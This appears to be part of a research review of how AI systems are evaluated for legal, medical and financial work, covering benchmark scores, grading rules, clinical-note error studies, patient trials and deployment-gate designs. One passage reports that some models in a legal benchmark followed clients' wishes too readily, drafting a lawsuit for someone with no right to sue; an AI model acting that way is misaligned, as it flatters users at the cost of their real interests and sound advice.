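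Scores on Harvey's private tasks have risen, but by an uncertain amount. The top score was 7.1% in May (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, 2026), 14.2% in July (Artificial Analysis, *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA*, 2026) and 27.1% in November (Vals AI, *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, 2026). In the July test, 13 of the 28 models passed no task. The three testers used different software or judges, and before the November test Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could meet, which had made up to 17 of the 120 tasks impossible to pass. With only 120 tasks, the 95% confidence interval around 27.1% is wide, about 20% to 36%.

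Records of the runs suggest that checking a draft helps more than just doing more work. In Harvey's May results, agents that checked a draft and then revised it scored 1.5 points higher on average, a large difference when the best score was 7.1%. Checking may not be the cause, since better models may check more often. On Legal Research Bench, Kimi K2.6 made 112 tool calls per question and passed 15.5%, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 29 and passed 42.9%.

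Self-contained questions can't test whether a model asks for missing facts. *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this by deliberately leaving important facts out of its consultation tasks and giving models credit for asking about them. In the drafting tasks, some models followed the client's wishes too readily, for instance by preparing a lawsuit for someone with no right to sue.

In the case analyses, models earned up to 92% of the points for stating the facts but at most 54% for citing the right statutes. Shi and colleagues also examined low-scoring answers from six models. All six models omitted key facts and core statutes, and five cited old or repealed law. The paper doesn't report how often each model made these errors.

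GPT-5.2's first place on PLawBench is doubtful. The paper gives it an average of 68.6% for drafting, but its scores on the two kinds of document were 58.3% and 63.4%, which average 60.8%. With the lower figure, GPT-5 would rank first. The benchmark's public page, Skylenage's *PLawbench*, has the same inconsistency. All the ranked models are at least about a year old.

The CoCoBench result is the hardest to interpret. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports that CoCounsel Legal took less than eight minutes on tasks that would take a lawyer about six hours. Reviewers assessed correctness, completeness, readability and fitness for professional use, but Alexander gives no scores for these, no error rate and no results for competing products. On the other 60% of tasks, CoCounsel's work could have been anywhere from almost as good as the expert's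 to dangerously wrong. The result is good evidence that the product can sometimes do expert-level work, but it tells us almost nothing about how often the product fails.

### All-or-nothing grading

Vals AI and Harvey pass a piece of work only if it meets every criterion, so even systems that get nearly everything right score low. Suppose a task has 30 criteria and an agent meets each of them 97% of the time. If the criteria are independent, its chance of passing is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%, even though it misses fewer than one criterion per task on average. The same calculation gives the chance that a long document contains no errors.

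| Chance of meeting each criterion | 10 criteria | 30 criteria | 60 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 5% |
| 97% | 74% | 40% | 16% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 55% |

Scores from tests with different rubric lengths are not comparable. Harvey's public tasks have about 60 criteria on average, while Legal Research Bench has about nine per question. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria on Harvey's private tasks and passed 27.1% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 earned only 85.4% of the available points on Legal Research Bench but passed 42.9% of the questions. On that benchmark, the average pass rate fell from 41.8% for questions with six or fewer criteria to 15.2% for those with 13 or more.

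If the 60 criteria in each task were independent, Argon's 96.3% success rate on individual criteria would imply a pass rate of only about 10% on whole tasks. Its actual pass rate was higher, probably because missed criteria cluster in the same tasks, as hallucinated claims do in the same answers.

All-or-nothing grading can also magnify a judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly failed 1% of the criteria an answer had met would reject 45% of perfect answers on a 60-criterion task. Drozdov and colleagues compared their judge's grades with those of three lawyers on 45 answers. The judge agreed with the lawyers' majority on 86.7% of the overall pass-or-fail results, about the same as the 87.9% agreement among the lawyers. This is reassuring for short rubrics, but it doesn't show that a judge would be as reliable with 60 criteria.

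Two arguments support the rule even for a draft that a lawyer will edit. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks is "not 80% useful", because a missing risk could change the terms of a deal. Vals AI argues that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one, because it may look sound. Both arguments are strongest for omissions, which an editor is least likely to catch.

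But some criteria are much less important than others. Harvey's rubrics cover formatting choices as well as legal conclusions, and a partner can fix a badly formatted table in a minute. Lawyers would fail some of these tests too. In the 2025 Vals study, they lost marks for leaving out parts of the reference answers. Neither Vals AI nor Harvey includes lawyers on its current leaderboard for comparison.

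For a draft that someone will edit, it is more useful to know what the system missed. Drozdov and colleagues give each criterion a weight from 1 to 3, with 3 for the most important. Across their 13 models, the results were roughly:

- 27% of answers passed;
- 4% met every criterion but failed the check on cited links;
- 39% missed only criteria with a weight of 1 or 2;
- 30% missed at least one criterion with a weight of 3.

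Few answers fell into the second group, which failed only on their links, so a citation check alone would reveal little. An editor could fix many answers in the third group, although Drozdov and colleagues warn that even the lower-weight criteria often concern a required statute or interpretation. An answer in the last group may need new research.

All-or-nothing grading is therefore reasonable for work that nobody will check, if every criterion is essential. It is too strict for measuring how much time a draft would save a lawyer.

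### Do single-question results predict whole-task results?

Drozdov and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They also had the 13 models answer the same questions in one attempt, without tools. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 42.9% to 8.7%, and the average drop was 22.5 points. The two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.70, so the simpler test was of some use. It identified the three best models, but among the other ten the correlation was only about 0.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro came fourth without tools and tenth with them.

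Results on factual-recall tests only sometimes match results on whole legal tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience and also leads Legal Research Bench, but it came tenth in the November test of Harvey's tasks. Claude Fable 5.2, which had the highest Omniscience Index, passed only 5% of Harvey's tasks and came 37th out of 44. The testing software may explain part of that result, since an earlier Claude Fable model came first when Artificial Analysis ran Harvey's tasks in July. Even so, the Omniscience Index would have been a poor guide for a firm choosing a model for document work.

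Faithfulness in summaries was no better at predicting performance on whole legal tasks. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly on Vectara's leaderboard, yet all three were among the top five on PLawBench. PLawBench gives credit for required content, so a model that adds unsupported details to summaries could still do well on it.

In the *LegalScope* tests, law exam scores helped identify models that were weak at casework but were little help in ranking the strong ones.

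A model's score on one whole-task test also only partly predicts its score on another. Thirty-five models appear on both of Vals AI's November leaderboards, and their scores on the two correlate at about 0.66. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 50.5% of the research questions but only 9.2% of Harvey's document tasks, while Muse Spark Open passed 38.5% and 25.0% respectively. Based on these scores, a firm would choose Opus 5.5 for legal research and Muse Spark Open for reviewing a folder of contracts.

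## Does the same hold in medicine and finance?

In medicine, as in law, AI systems leave information out more often than they invent it, and high benchmark scores do not guarantee good results in use. The evidence about benchmark scores is better in medicine than in law because researchers have run trials with members of the public, clinicians and patients. There is much less evidence from finance, and it comes mainly from one test that used only AI judges.

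### Errors in clinical notes

An AI scribe drafts the doctor's note from a recording or transcript of the consultation. The draft is easier to check than a legal memo, because the transcript shows what the doctor and patient said.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each on 25 transcripts. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

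| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Share of errors that were major | 44% | 17% |

Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. The 3.45% omission rate also understates how often clinically relevant information was left out, because its denominator includes transcript sentences with no clinical relevance, such as greetings.

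The 1.47% pools results from good and bad set-ups, and apparently from one experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes themselves, so it is not the error rate of any one system. One change of prompt cut the major hallucinations in 25 notes from 4 to 1, while having the model extract a list of facts first raised them to 25. Another set-up produced no major omissions, but with only 25 notes, the true rate could still be as high as 11% of notes. The team also adjusted its prompts in response to earlier results, which tends to make the best result look better than it would on new consultations.

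Asgari and colleagues say their best set-ups made fewer errors than people do, citing an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. One of those set-ups made 84 omissions in 25 notes, or 3.4 per note, which is only slightly fewer than four, and different people did the counting in the two studies. In the team's own comparison, clinicians hallucinated slightly more than the AI but omitted less. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product had used the baseline prompts, and the model dates from 2023, so the grading method is more useful today than the rates.

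Errors in real clinics can look different. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024 (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). The doctors rated 356 of the drafts and found omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5%, and an error that could cause serious harm in 5.3%. If those drafts were typical, about 400 drafts in two months contained a potentially serious error.

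The 11.5% figure is lower than the GPT-4 experiments suggest. The notes in those experiments averaged 29 sentences, so at an error rate of 1.47% per sentence, about 35% of them would contain a hallucination if errors were independent. A better tool, or errors clustering in fewer notes, could explain the difference. The Davis doctors also judged the notes from memory, usually a few hours after the visit, so they may have missed errors they would have caught with a transcript.

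Some errors are much easier to notice than others. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-speaking clinic whose scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into "plantenzorg", which means plant care. No doctor who read that would sign it. One of the Davis drafts wrongly said that a patient should continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. That error is harder to notice because it reads like any other instruction. Lawyers have the same problem when a tool misdescribes a real case.

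Medical researchers often skip the checks that would show whether a result holds in other settings. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation. Only two tested the system on data from other institutions or populations, and only one analysed the risk to patients. The reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%, too widely for an average to mean much.

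### Benchmark scores and results in use

The clearest evidence that the score a model gets on its own can be misleading comes from a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmark papers.) The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked which conditions might be the cause and what care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

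| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

The control group named a relevant condition more often than the people with AI help and chose the level of care about as well. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting the necessary facts from people.

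Information got lost in both directions between people and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. The models' replies included a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but many people left it out of their final answer. Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for human testing, did not predict these failures. In several cases a model scored above 80% on matching exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%. Results with simulated patients were only weakly related to results with real people for the level of care, and unrelated for the conditions.

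Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, split the fall from 95% to 34% into steps:

- Replacing the doctors' descriptions with single messages from patients lowers the score to 83%.
- Letting the exchange run over several messages lowers it to 64%.
- Leaving the final answer to the person lowers it to 34%.

A better benchmark could capture the first two steps, which account for 31 points, but only a study of people can measure the other 30, which depend on what people do with the advice. The sizes of the first two steps depend on which is taken first, and the split comes from a single study, so "about half" is a safer summary than either figure. A tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice is in much the same position as these participants, since neither knows which facts matter.

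*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether feedback from a language model helps health workers at two clinics in Nigeria. The workers drafted a care plan for each of 660 patients, then revised it after reading the feedback. They said it helped them give better care in 95% of visits. A physician examined each patient separately and later rated both plans without being told which was which.

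The result depended on who rated the plans. Academic doctors who saw only the written records of 59 patients found errors in 63% of the original plans and in 16 percentage points fewer of the revised ones. The physicians who had met those patients saw a drop of only about 4 points, which could easily be chance. Across the main sample of 450 patients, they saw a drop of about 1 point. The academic doctors had more training and may have been the better judges, especially of untreated high blood pressure. But laboratory tests also showed no significant increase in the detection of malaria, urinary infections or anaemia with the AI feedback.

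The same problem could arise in law, because the trials in which law students used AI also relied on graders who read the finished work. A memo could earn a higher grade without improving the client's position.

A larger trial in Kenya shows how hard it is to measure whether AI advice improves patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without AI advice. Reviewers judged the AI-assisted group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans to be better. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in that group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment, the estimate favoured AI but was compatible with no effect. Detecting a modest difference in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

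The Kenyan trial also tested the assumption that professionals will follow good advice and reject bad advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the system's most urgent alerts and judged 4.2% of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. It rated 918 mostly or definitely safe, but found the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases. So at least 634 of these decisions were about advice the panel considered safe. In Nigeria, health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

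Specialists have done better. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a research system built by Google. There were fewer errors overall when a cardiologist oversaw the system, and AMIE corrected itself when asked about a hallucination. ChatGPT, by contrast, told Steven Schwartz that *Varghese* was real. The value of a review evidently depends on the reviewer's expertise as well as on the tool.

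### A score for capital markets

Investment bankers use AI to extract the terms of a bond from its prospectus, profile a company or find comparable deals. Prerit Ahuja, a researcher who works in investment banking, argues that a fluent draft is of little use unless a banker can defend it with the source documents in hand. Ahuja (2026), in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, therefore scores each piece of work from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions:

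- factual accuracy;
- evidence traceability, or whether a reviewer can find the source of each claim;
- numerical consistency;
- workflow completeness, or whether the model did every part of the task;
- source discipline, or whether it added anything unsupported;
- decision usefulness;
- reviewability, or whether a person can check how the model produced the work.

The overall score is a weighted average, and the weights can vary with the task. A claim with no traceable source fails on traceability even if it is true. The Stanford graders applied a similar rule when they marked a correct answer incomplete because a key claim had no citation.

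Suppose a model reports every term of a bond correctly but gives no sources, and scores 0 on traceability and 5 on everything else. Its overall score is 4.3 out of 5 with equal weights, and 3.5 with the weights Ahuja suggests for retrieval tasks, where traceability counts for 30%. The overall score can therefore hide the failure the test was designed to expose, which is why Ahuja also recommends a minimum score for each dimension.

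Four models attempted five tasks based on company filings, public deal documents and some invented term sheets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the results in the first five rows below, and the last row averages the grades of four judge models.

| Task | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the terms of a bond | 4.95 | 4.80 | 4.62 | 4.11 |
| Find matching clauses | 4.74 | 4.57 | 4.71 | 2.51 |
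| Write a company profile | 4.05 | 4.00 | 4.48 | 2.33 |
| Compare a merger with earlier deals | 4.68 | 4.68 | 4.18 | 3.46 |
| Extract the terms of a share offering | 4.76 | 4.48 | 4.19 | 3.76 |
| All tasks, four judges | 4.31 | 4.30 | 4.09 | 3.15 |

In the company profiles, Opus and Sonnet both got full marks for source discipline, but only about 3 for completeness and 2.67 for usefulness, because they left out parts of what the task required. A test that checked only for unsupported statements would have rated these profiles highly despite these omissions.

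All four judges put Llama last, so that result is fairly secure. They disagreed about which of the other three models was best, and Sonnet ranked its own work first. Across the 20 combinations of model and task, the rankings by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of only 0.03. No bankers graded the work, and each model produced only 26 pieces, apparently including just three company profiles.

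The documents were also unrealistically short. Ahuja cut each one to 6,000 tokens so that every model received the same text, although a prospectus can run to 200 pages. The test therefore could not show whether a model would miss a restriction on page 90. The study is a good account of what a banker should check, but weak evidence of how often current models make these mistakes.

### How the three fields differ

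| | Law | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a reference answer? | Yes for whether a case exists, often contested for how it applies | Yes for what a patient said and for some diagnoses, less often for treatment | Yes for figures in a filing, less often for which deals are comparable |
| How soon does an error show? | Often within weeks in court, perhaps years later in a contract | Within days, after years or never | At review, or after the deal has closed |
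| Who bears the cost? | The client, and sometimes the lawyer | Mainly the patient | The client, investors and the bank |
| Must an outside body approve the tool? | Usually not | Sometimes | Usually not |

In court, the opposing lawyers have a reason to look for false citations and a judge to report them to. Doctors' notes don't get this kind of adversarial checking. If a patient gets worse, an error in the note may have led to the wrong treatment, but the patient may also have declined despite the right one. Medicine therefore needs trials to detect harm that a court might uncover by looking up a case. Legal advice that never reaches a court is more like medicine in this respect, and Charlotin's database of court decisions provides little evidence about it.

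The person harmed by an error is often not the person who chose the tool. A hospital that considered only its own legal costs, or a law firm that considered only sanctions, would accept more errors than its patients or clients would.

### Medical-device review

A law firm can set its own threshold and waive it when a deadline is close, but the maker of a higher-risk medical device cannot. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews such devices before they go on sale, and in the European Union independent organisations called notified bodies assess them. The maker has to state what the device is for, provide evidence for that use, and report serious harm after launch. A major change to the device may require another review, whereas a law firm usually learns of a change to its AI tool only if the vendor announces it.

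Approval is weaker evidence than it may sound, because many American devices qualify by being substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which may not require a new clinical trial. American law also excludes some software from the definition of a medical device, including some administrative tools and some tools that give clinicians advice whose basis they can check for themselves. A hospital may therefore be the first organisation outside the vendor to test an AI scribe. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* points out that independent testing is difficult because the products are proprietary. Legal researchers have the same difficulty.

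Unlike most benchmark builders, medical device makers also consider both how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do. Asgari and colleagues adapted this method, using five levels of likelihood and five of harm, from "minor" to "catastrophic", which covers deaths or permanent incapacity among several patients. Such a grid keeps many trivial errors from hiding a rare dangerous one. But the grid Asgari and colleagues used treats any likelihood below 1% as "very low", and 1% of the notes in the Davis pilot would be about 75 in two months.

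A local gate can also be more precise than market-wide approval. Several Taiwanese hospitals used a language model to help nurses write handover notes, according to *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*. In early tests, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. The team tightened the prompts and required nurses to confirm every note, but judged the remaining risk unacceptable. It stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly, but kept the model for summarising examination reports. A law firm could likewise use a model to summarise a judgment but take the citation from a database.

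### Which findings recur?

Omissions are the best-supported problem common to all three fields, appearing in legal research tests, both studies of clinical notes and the company profiles. In law and medicine, changing the prompt or workflow altered systems' error rates even though the model stayed the same. In law and finance, tests separated weak models from strong ones more reliably than they ranked the strong ones.

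The evidence that professionals often fail to filter AI advice well is stronger in medicine, where it comes from trials, than in law, where it comes mostly from court incidents. Sources from the wrong date cause problems in both fields, as in the cardiology test by Masimov and colleagues.

Other findings come only from law. Only law has a large public record of fabricated authorities, and only the legal studies show how error rates vary by jurisdiction or court. The comparison between the compounding formula and actual answers also comes from a single study of legal systems. However, law has no equivalent of the Kenyan trial, so nobody knows whether a tool that writes better memos leads to better results for clients.

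## How should a deployment gate be designed?

Two gate designs published in 2026 give rules for deciding whether to release a system, but neither comes with evidence that a system that passes will do well in use. A law firm can get better evidence by rejecting weak tools on public scores, testing the rest on a sample of its own past work, and then running a supervised trial. In the example below, this takes about 750 lawyer hours, and the firm has to repeat much of the work whenever the model changes.

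### What may a score decide?

Software teams often approve a system on its test score alone. The gate in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, for example, admits a new version of a marketing assistant if it passes five tests. The main argument for this is speed. The assistant's developers made more than 20 internal releases in four weeks, and a typical run of the gate took under seven minutes. They could not have run a user trial for every release, so the realistic alternative was to have someone judge each one from a few outputs.

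A benchmark score can justify deploying a tool only if it contains the information the decision depends on. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) formalizes this condition by defining a benchmark as complete for a decision if any two candidates with the same results call for the same action. Two research tools might each invent a citation in 1% of answers, while one misdescribes real cases in 2% of answers and the other in 20%. A firm should treat these tools differently, so a test for invented citations alone is incomplete for deciding whether to deploy them. Someone also has to measure the misdescriptions, because further analysis of the same results can't reveal them.

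Mansouri and Arai's examples come from chemistry and materials science. In one, a rule that predicted the result of one toxicity test from seven others was wrong for 1.19% of compounds. A stricter rule required running the missing test on every compound whose result was uncertain, which cut the errors to 0.027%. But it treated more than 99% of the compounds as uncertain, so the improvement came from measuring almost everything directly.

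Other researchers trust rankings more than scores. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt argues that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes the best evidence for trusting them. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a well-known image recognition test, with new pictures, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. A benchmark can therefore identify the better of two systems even if its error rates are wrong.

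The case for rankings is weaker for language models, as Hardt acknowledges. Developers train them on huge collections of web text, so one model may have seen more material like the test than another. When a benchmark combines many tasks, adding a weak model to the comparison can change the order of the top models. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) reports that benchmarks of similar skills rank language models in contradictory ways. The paper's remedy is to train every model on the same task-specific data before the test, which a law firm buying a finished product usually can't do.

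Using benchmark scores to reject systems is safer than using them to approve systems. A tool that fails an easy test has a real weakness, but one that passes may still fail at harder work. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) warns that an agent that succeeds on a simplistic benchmark may struggle to process ambiguous letters from citizens.

Utah relies on a supervised trial in which the AI does the actual work. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions (*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions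 reach a pharmacy, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Fortune (2026) instead reported that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and 10% of later ones.

If doctors found no serious errors in 250 prescription renewals, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 1.2%, but only for the mix of drugs in that sample. To support the same limit for each drug category, they would need to review 250 renewals in each and again find no serious errors. A law firm faces the same choice between reviewing one sample drawn from all its practice areas and reviewing each area separately.

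A trial can reveal failures that arise when people use the system, which a test of the system alone would miss. In the British study of medical advice, people using the models did much worse than the models alone. A trial also allows a comparison with current practice. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that clinicians often approve ordinary renewals from a queue with limited review of each patient, so perfection would be the wrong standard for the AI.

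However, trials are slow, expose patients or clients to errors, and are usually too small to rule out rare disasters. A trial in which a doctor checks every prescription renewal also gives only indirect evidence about renewals that nobody checks.

A firm can combine these approaches by rejecting tools on public scores, testing tools on its own work to decide which one to trial, and using the trial to decide whether to permit routine use with review. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that even an accurate error rate justifies a decision only if the decision rule reflects costs and benefits, treats subgroups fairly and has no harmful wider effects. A gate that passes a tool on its average error rate could fail the fairness condition if most of the errors affected immigration clients.

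### Two published gates

*MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) describes a gate that requires a system to reach a minimum score on every dimension of quality as well as on average. A judge model and human experts can each score the outputs, with separate minimums for each. The team responsible for the system chooses the dimensions and minimums and records its reasons on a card for each version.

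The team applied the method to a tool from Redo.io, a non-profit that Komarla founded. The tool supports claims under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence by showing racial disparities in similar cases. Ordinary software calculates the statistics, and a language model drafts an explanation, which a lawyer must review before filing. The team scored 30 of the tool's reports on nine dimensions. The average score was 0.92 out of 1 from the judge and 0.88 from three experts, but for comparing different statistical methods, the scores were only 0.74 and 0.76.

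The team decided to revise the tool instead of releasing it, but it had not set any floors beforehand, so the case did not really test the gate. Komarla and Szymanski acknowledge this and calculate that a floor of 0.80 on every dimension would have blocked release. The scores were also doubtful, because agreement among the experts was only 0.08 on a measure similar to kappa, and on four dimensions the judge gave the same score in all 450 evaluations.

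Like the minimum scores that Ahuja recommends for finance, these floors are better than an average alone. But the MERCI rule compares average scores with the floors without allowing for sampling error, so a tool tested on 30 reports could pass by luck. A team can also ignore the human floors when its experts disagree too much, so approval could then depend on the judge model alone in the cases where quality is hardest to assess.

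The automated release gate has five fixed thresholds:

| Test | Threshold | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | At least 80% | Allows for new features, since earlier versions scored about 92–95% |
| Keeping track of earlier research steps | At least 90% | Users notice lost context and find it hard to recover |
| Safety | At least 95% | Near-zero tolerance for failures, with room for borderline queries |
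| Citing a source where one is needed | At least 80% | Users expect sources for at least four in five such claims |
| Response time | 95% of answers within 15 seconds | Testers gave up after longer waits |

The gate rejects a version if any result is far worse than its threshold, and holds it for human review if the shortfall is smaller. For percentage scores, "far worse" means below 70% of the threshold, so a version could fail a third of its safety tests and still be held rather than rejected. Even the 95% safety threshold allows one failure in 20, which is hard to reconcile with near-zero tolerance.

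*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* reports 38 runs of a gate that admitted 36 versions of an assistant and rejected two. Both rejected versions cited a source in only half of the answers that needed one. The other four tests would have let both versions through. This is evidence that the gate can catch a serious fault, but the assistant had not yet launched, so there were no customer results to compare with the gate's decisions. The paper also reports that no admitted version led to a rejection in later runs, but those runs used the same gate.

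Two people also judged 60 answers without seeing the gate's verdicts. Their agreement with the gate had a kappa of 0.17 for one and zero for the other. Some disagreement was inevitable, because 16 of the 20 answers that failed the gate did so because they were slow, which a reader cannot see. But a judge model also rejected 9 of the 40 answers that the gate had passed, for faults such as invented product features.

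For legal work, *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* suggests making citations the main test and adding a check that the cited source supports the claim. A law firm would need that check because the existing test requires only that a source be present, so an answer citing the fake *Varghese* decision could have passed.

### Gates on single answers

A gate can also work on one answer at a time. The system releases an answer if its confidence is high enough, and otherwise abstains or sends the question to a person. A model's confidence is often misplaced, so the developer has to find out what level is high enough.

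Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, do this with a calibration set of questions whose answers they know. They ask the model each question ten times and measure how much the meaning of its answers varies. They then consider a range of thresholds for this uncertainty score. For each one, they count the errors among the answers it would release and calculate an upper confidence limit on the error rate. They choose the threshold that releases the most answers while keeping the upper limit at or below a target, *α*. With confidence of at least 1 − *δ*, the result is:

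P(error | *U* ≤ *t*) ≤ *α*

Here *U* is an answer's uncertainty score and *t* is the threshold. If a firm sets both *α* and *δ* at 5%, it can be 95% confident that, in the long run, no more than 5% of the released answers will be wrong. The guarantee covers the released answers as a group, so any particular answer may be less than 95% likely to be right.

Qwen2.5-14B got 8.8% of trivia questions wrong in the tests. With a target error rate of 5%, the method released 62% of the model's answers, and 4.0% of those were wrong. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B got 16.3% of the questions wrong. In 34 of 100 trials, no threshold met the target for this model, and in the others the method released an average of only 24% of its answers. All the models tested were small and are now old, so the method should release more answers from a current model.

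The proof corrects for trying many thresholds, but the experiments omit this correction on the assumption that the error rate changes steadily with the threshold. This makes a threshold more likely to pass by chance. For Vicuna-13B on multiple-choice questions, the method found a threshold for the 5% target in only 14 of 100 trials, and on average 5.5% of the released answers were wrong.

A legal tool would often need a stricter target. Supporting an error rate limit of 1% takes at least 299 released answers with no errors, so lawyers would have to grade about 600 answers if the threshold released half of them.

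The guarantee also assumes that the calibration questions and future questions are exchangeable, so it can fail when the mix of questions changes. Suppose a tool's released answers are wrong 2% of the time on employment law and 12% of the time on immigration law. If immigration accounts for a tenth of the released answers and employment for the rest, the overall error rate is 3%, below a 5% target. If the firm takes on more immigration work and its share rises to half, the error rate becomes 7%, even though neither the tool nor the threshold has changed.

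The guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested a related method, which gives a set of possible answers that should include the right one 90% of the time. The study changed only the temperature and the numerical precision at which models ran. In one set-up on a hard multiple-choice test, the sets included the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration, but only 63.9% of the time on average when the settings differed. A vendor might change such settings to save money without thinking of it as a new version.

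Another version of the method removes individual claims from an answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, calibrated this version on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims written by a different model. Accuracy could then fall below the level the method is supposed to guarantee, especially in mathematics. Strict accuracy targets also left some answers empty, and empty answers count as accurate under the usual measure.

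Researchers have proposed partial fixes. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new one, and *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) adjusts for changes in the mix of subgroups. Neither method can help much with immigration questions if the calibration set contains nothing like them. A newer method, in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), still assumes that calibration and future cases come from the same source. A firm could sensibly use a confidence threshold to decide which answers need a second reader, but it would have to recalibrate the threshold after any change in the product or the firm's practice.

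### A worked gate for a research tool

Suppose a firm's lawyers expect to ask a research tool 5,000 questions a year. Half will be about employment law, a third about commercial law and a sixth about property law. The firm has already rejected the tools with poor public results and wants to know whether to approve the most promising of the rest.

Designing a deployment gate begins with writing down the permitted use. For example, lawyers may use the tool for internal memos in three named areas of law, but not for court filings or in other areas. They must open every cited authority before relying on it.

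The firm then draws 300 past matters at random, in proportion to the three areas, and takes one research question from each. Taking several questions from the same matter would save time but provide less independent evidence. For each question, a lawyer uses the old memo and a fresh check of the law to list what a complete answer must contain. This also shows how often the firm's own memos left out something important, which is 10% of the time in this example.

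Before running the tool, the firm sets a separate limit for each kind of failure. The tool passes only if the upper 95% confidence limit on each failure rate is below the firm's limit:

| Answers with at least one | Answers tested | Firm's limit | Most failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented authority | 1,000 | 1% | 4 |
| Unsupported claim that could change the advice | 300 | 5% | 8 |
| Important omission | 300 | 10% | 21 |

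The omission limit matches the firm's own record. A tool that gave 12 unsupported answers out of 300 would fail even though its observed rate is 4%, because its true rate could be above 6%.

The test for invented authorities is larger because software can do most of the checking. The firm runs another 700 past questions through the tool, looks up every citation in a case database, and has lawyers examine only those that the software cannot match. With 300 answers, the firm would have to reject a tool for a single invented authority, so a tool whose true rate is 0.2% of answers would fail 45% of the time, compared with about 5% with 1,000 answers.

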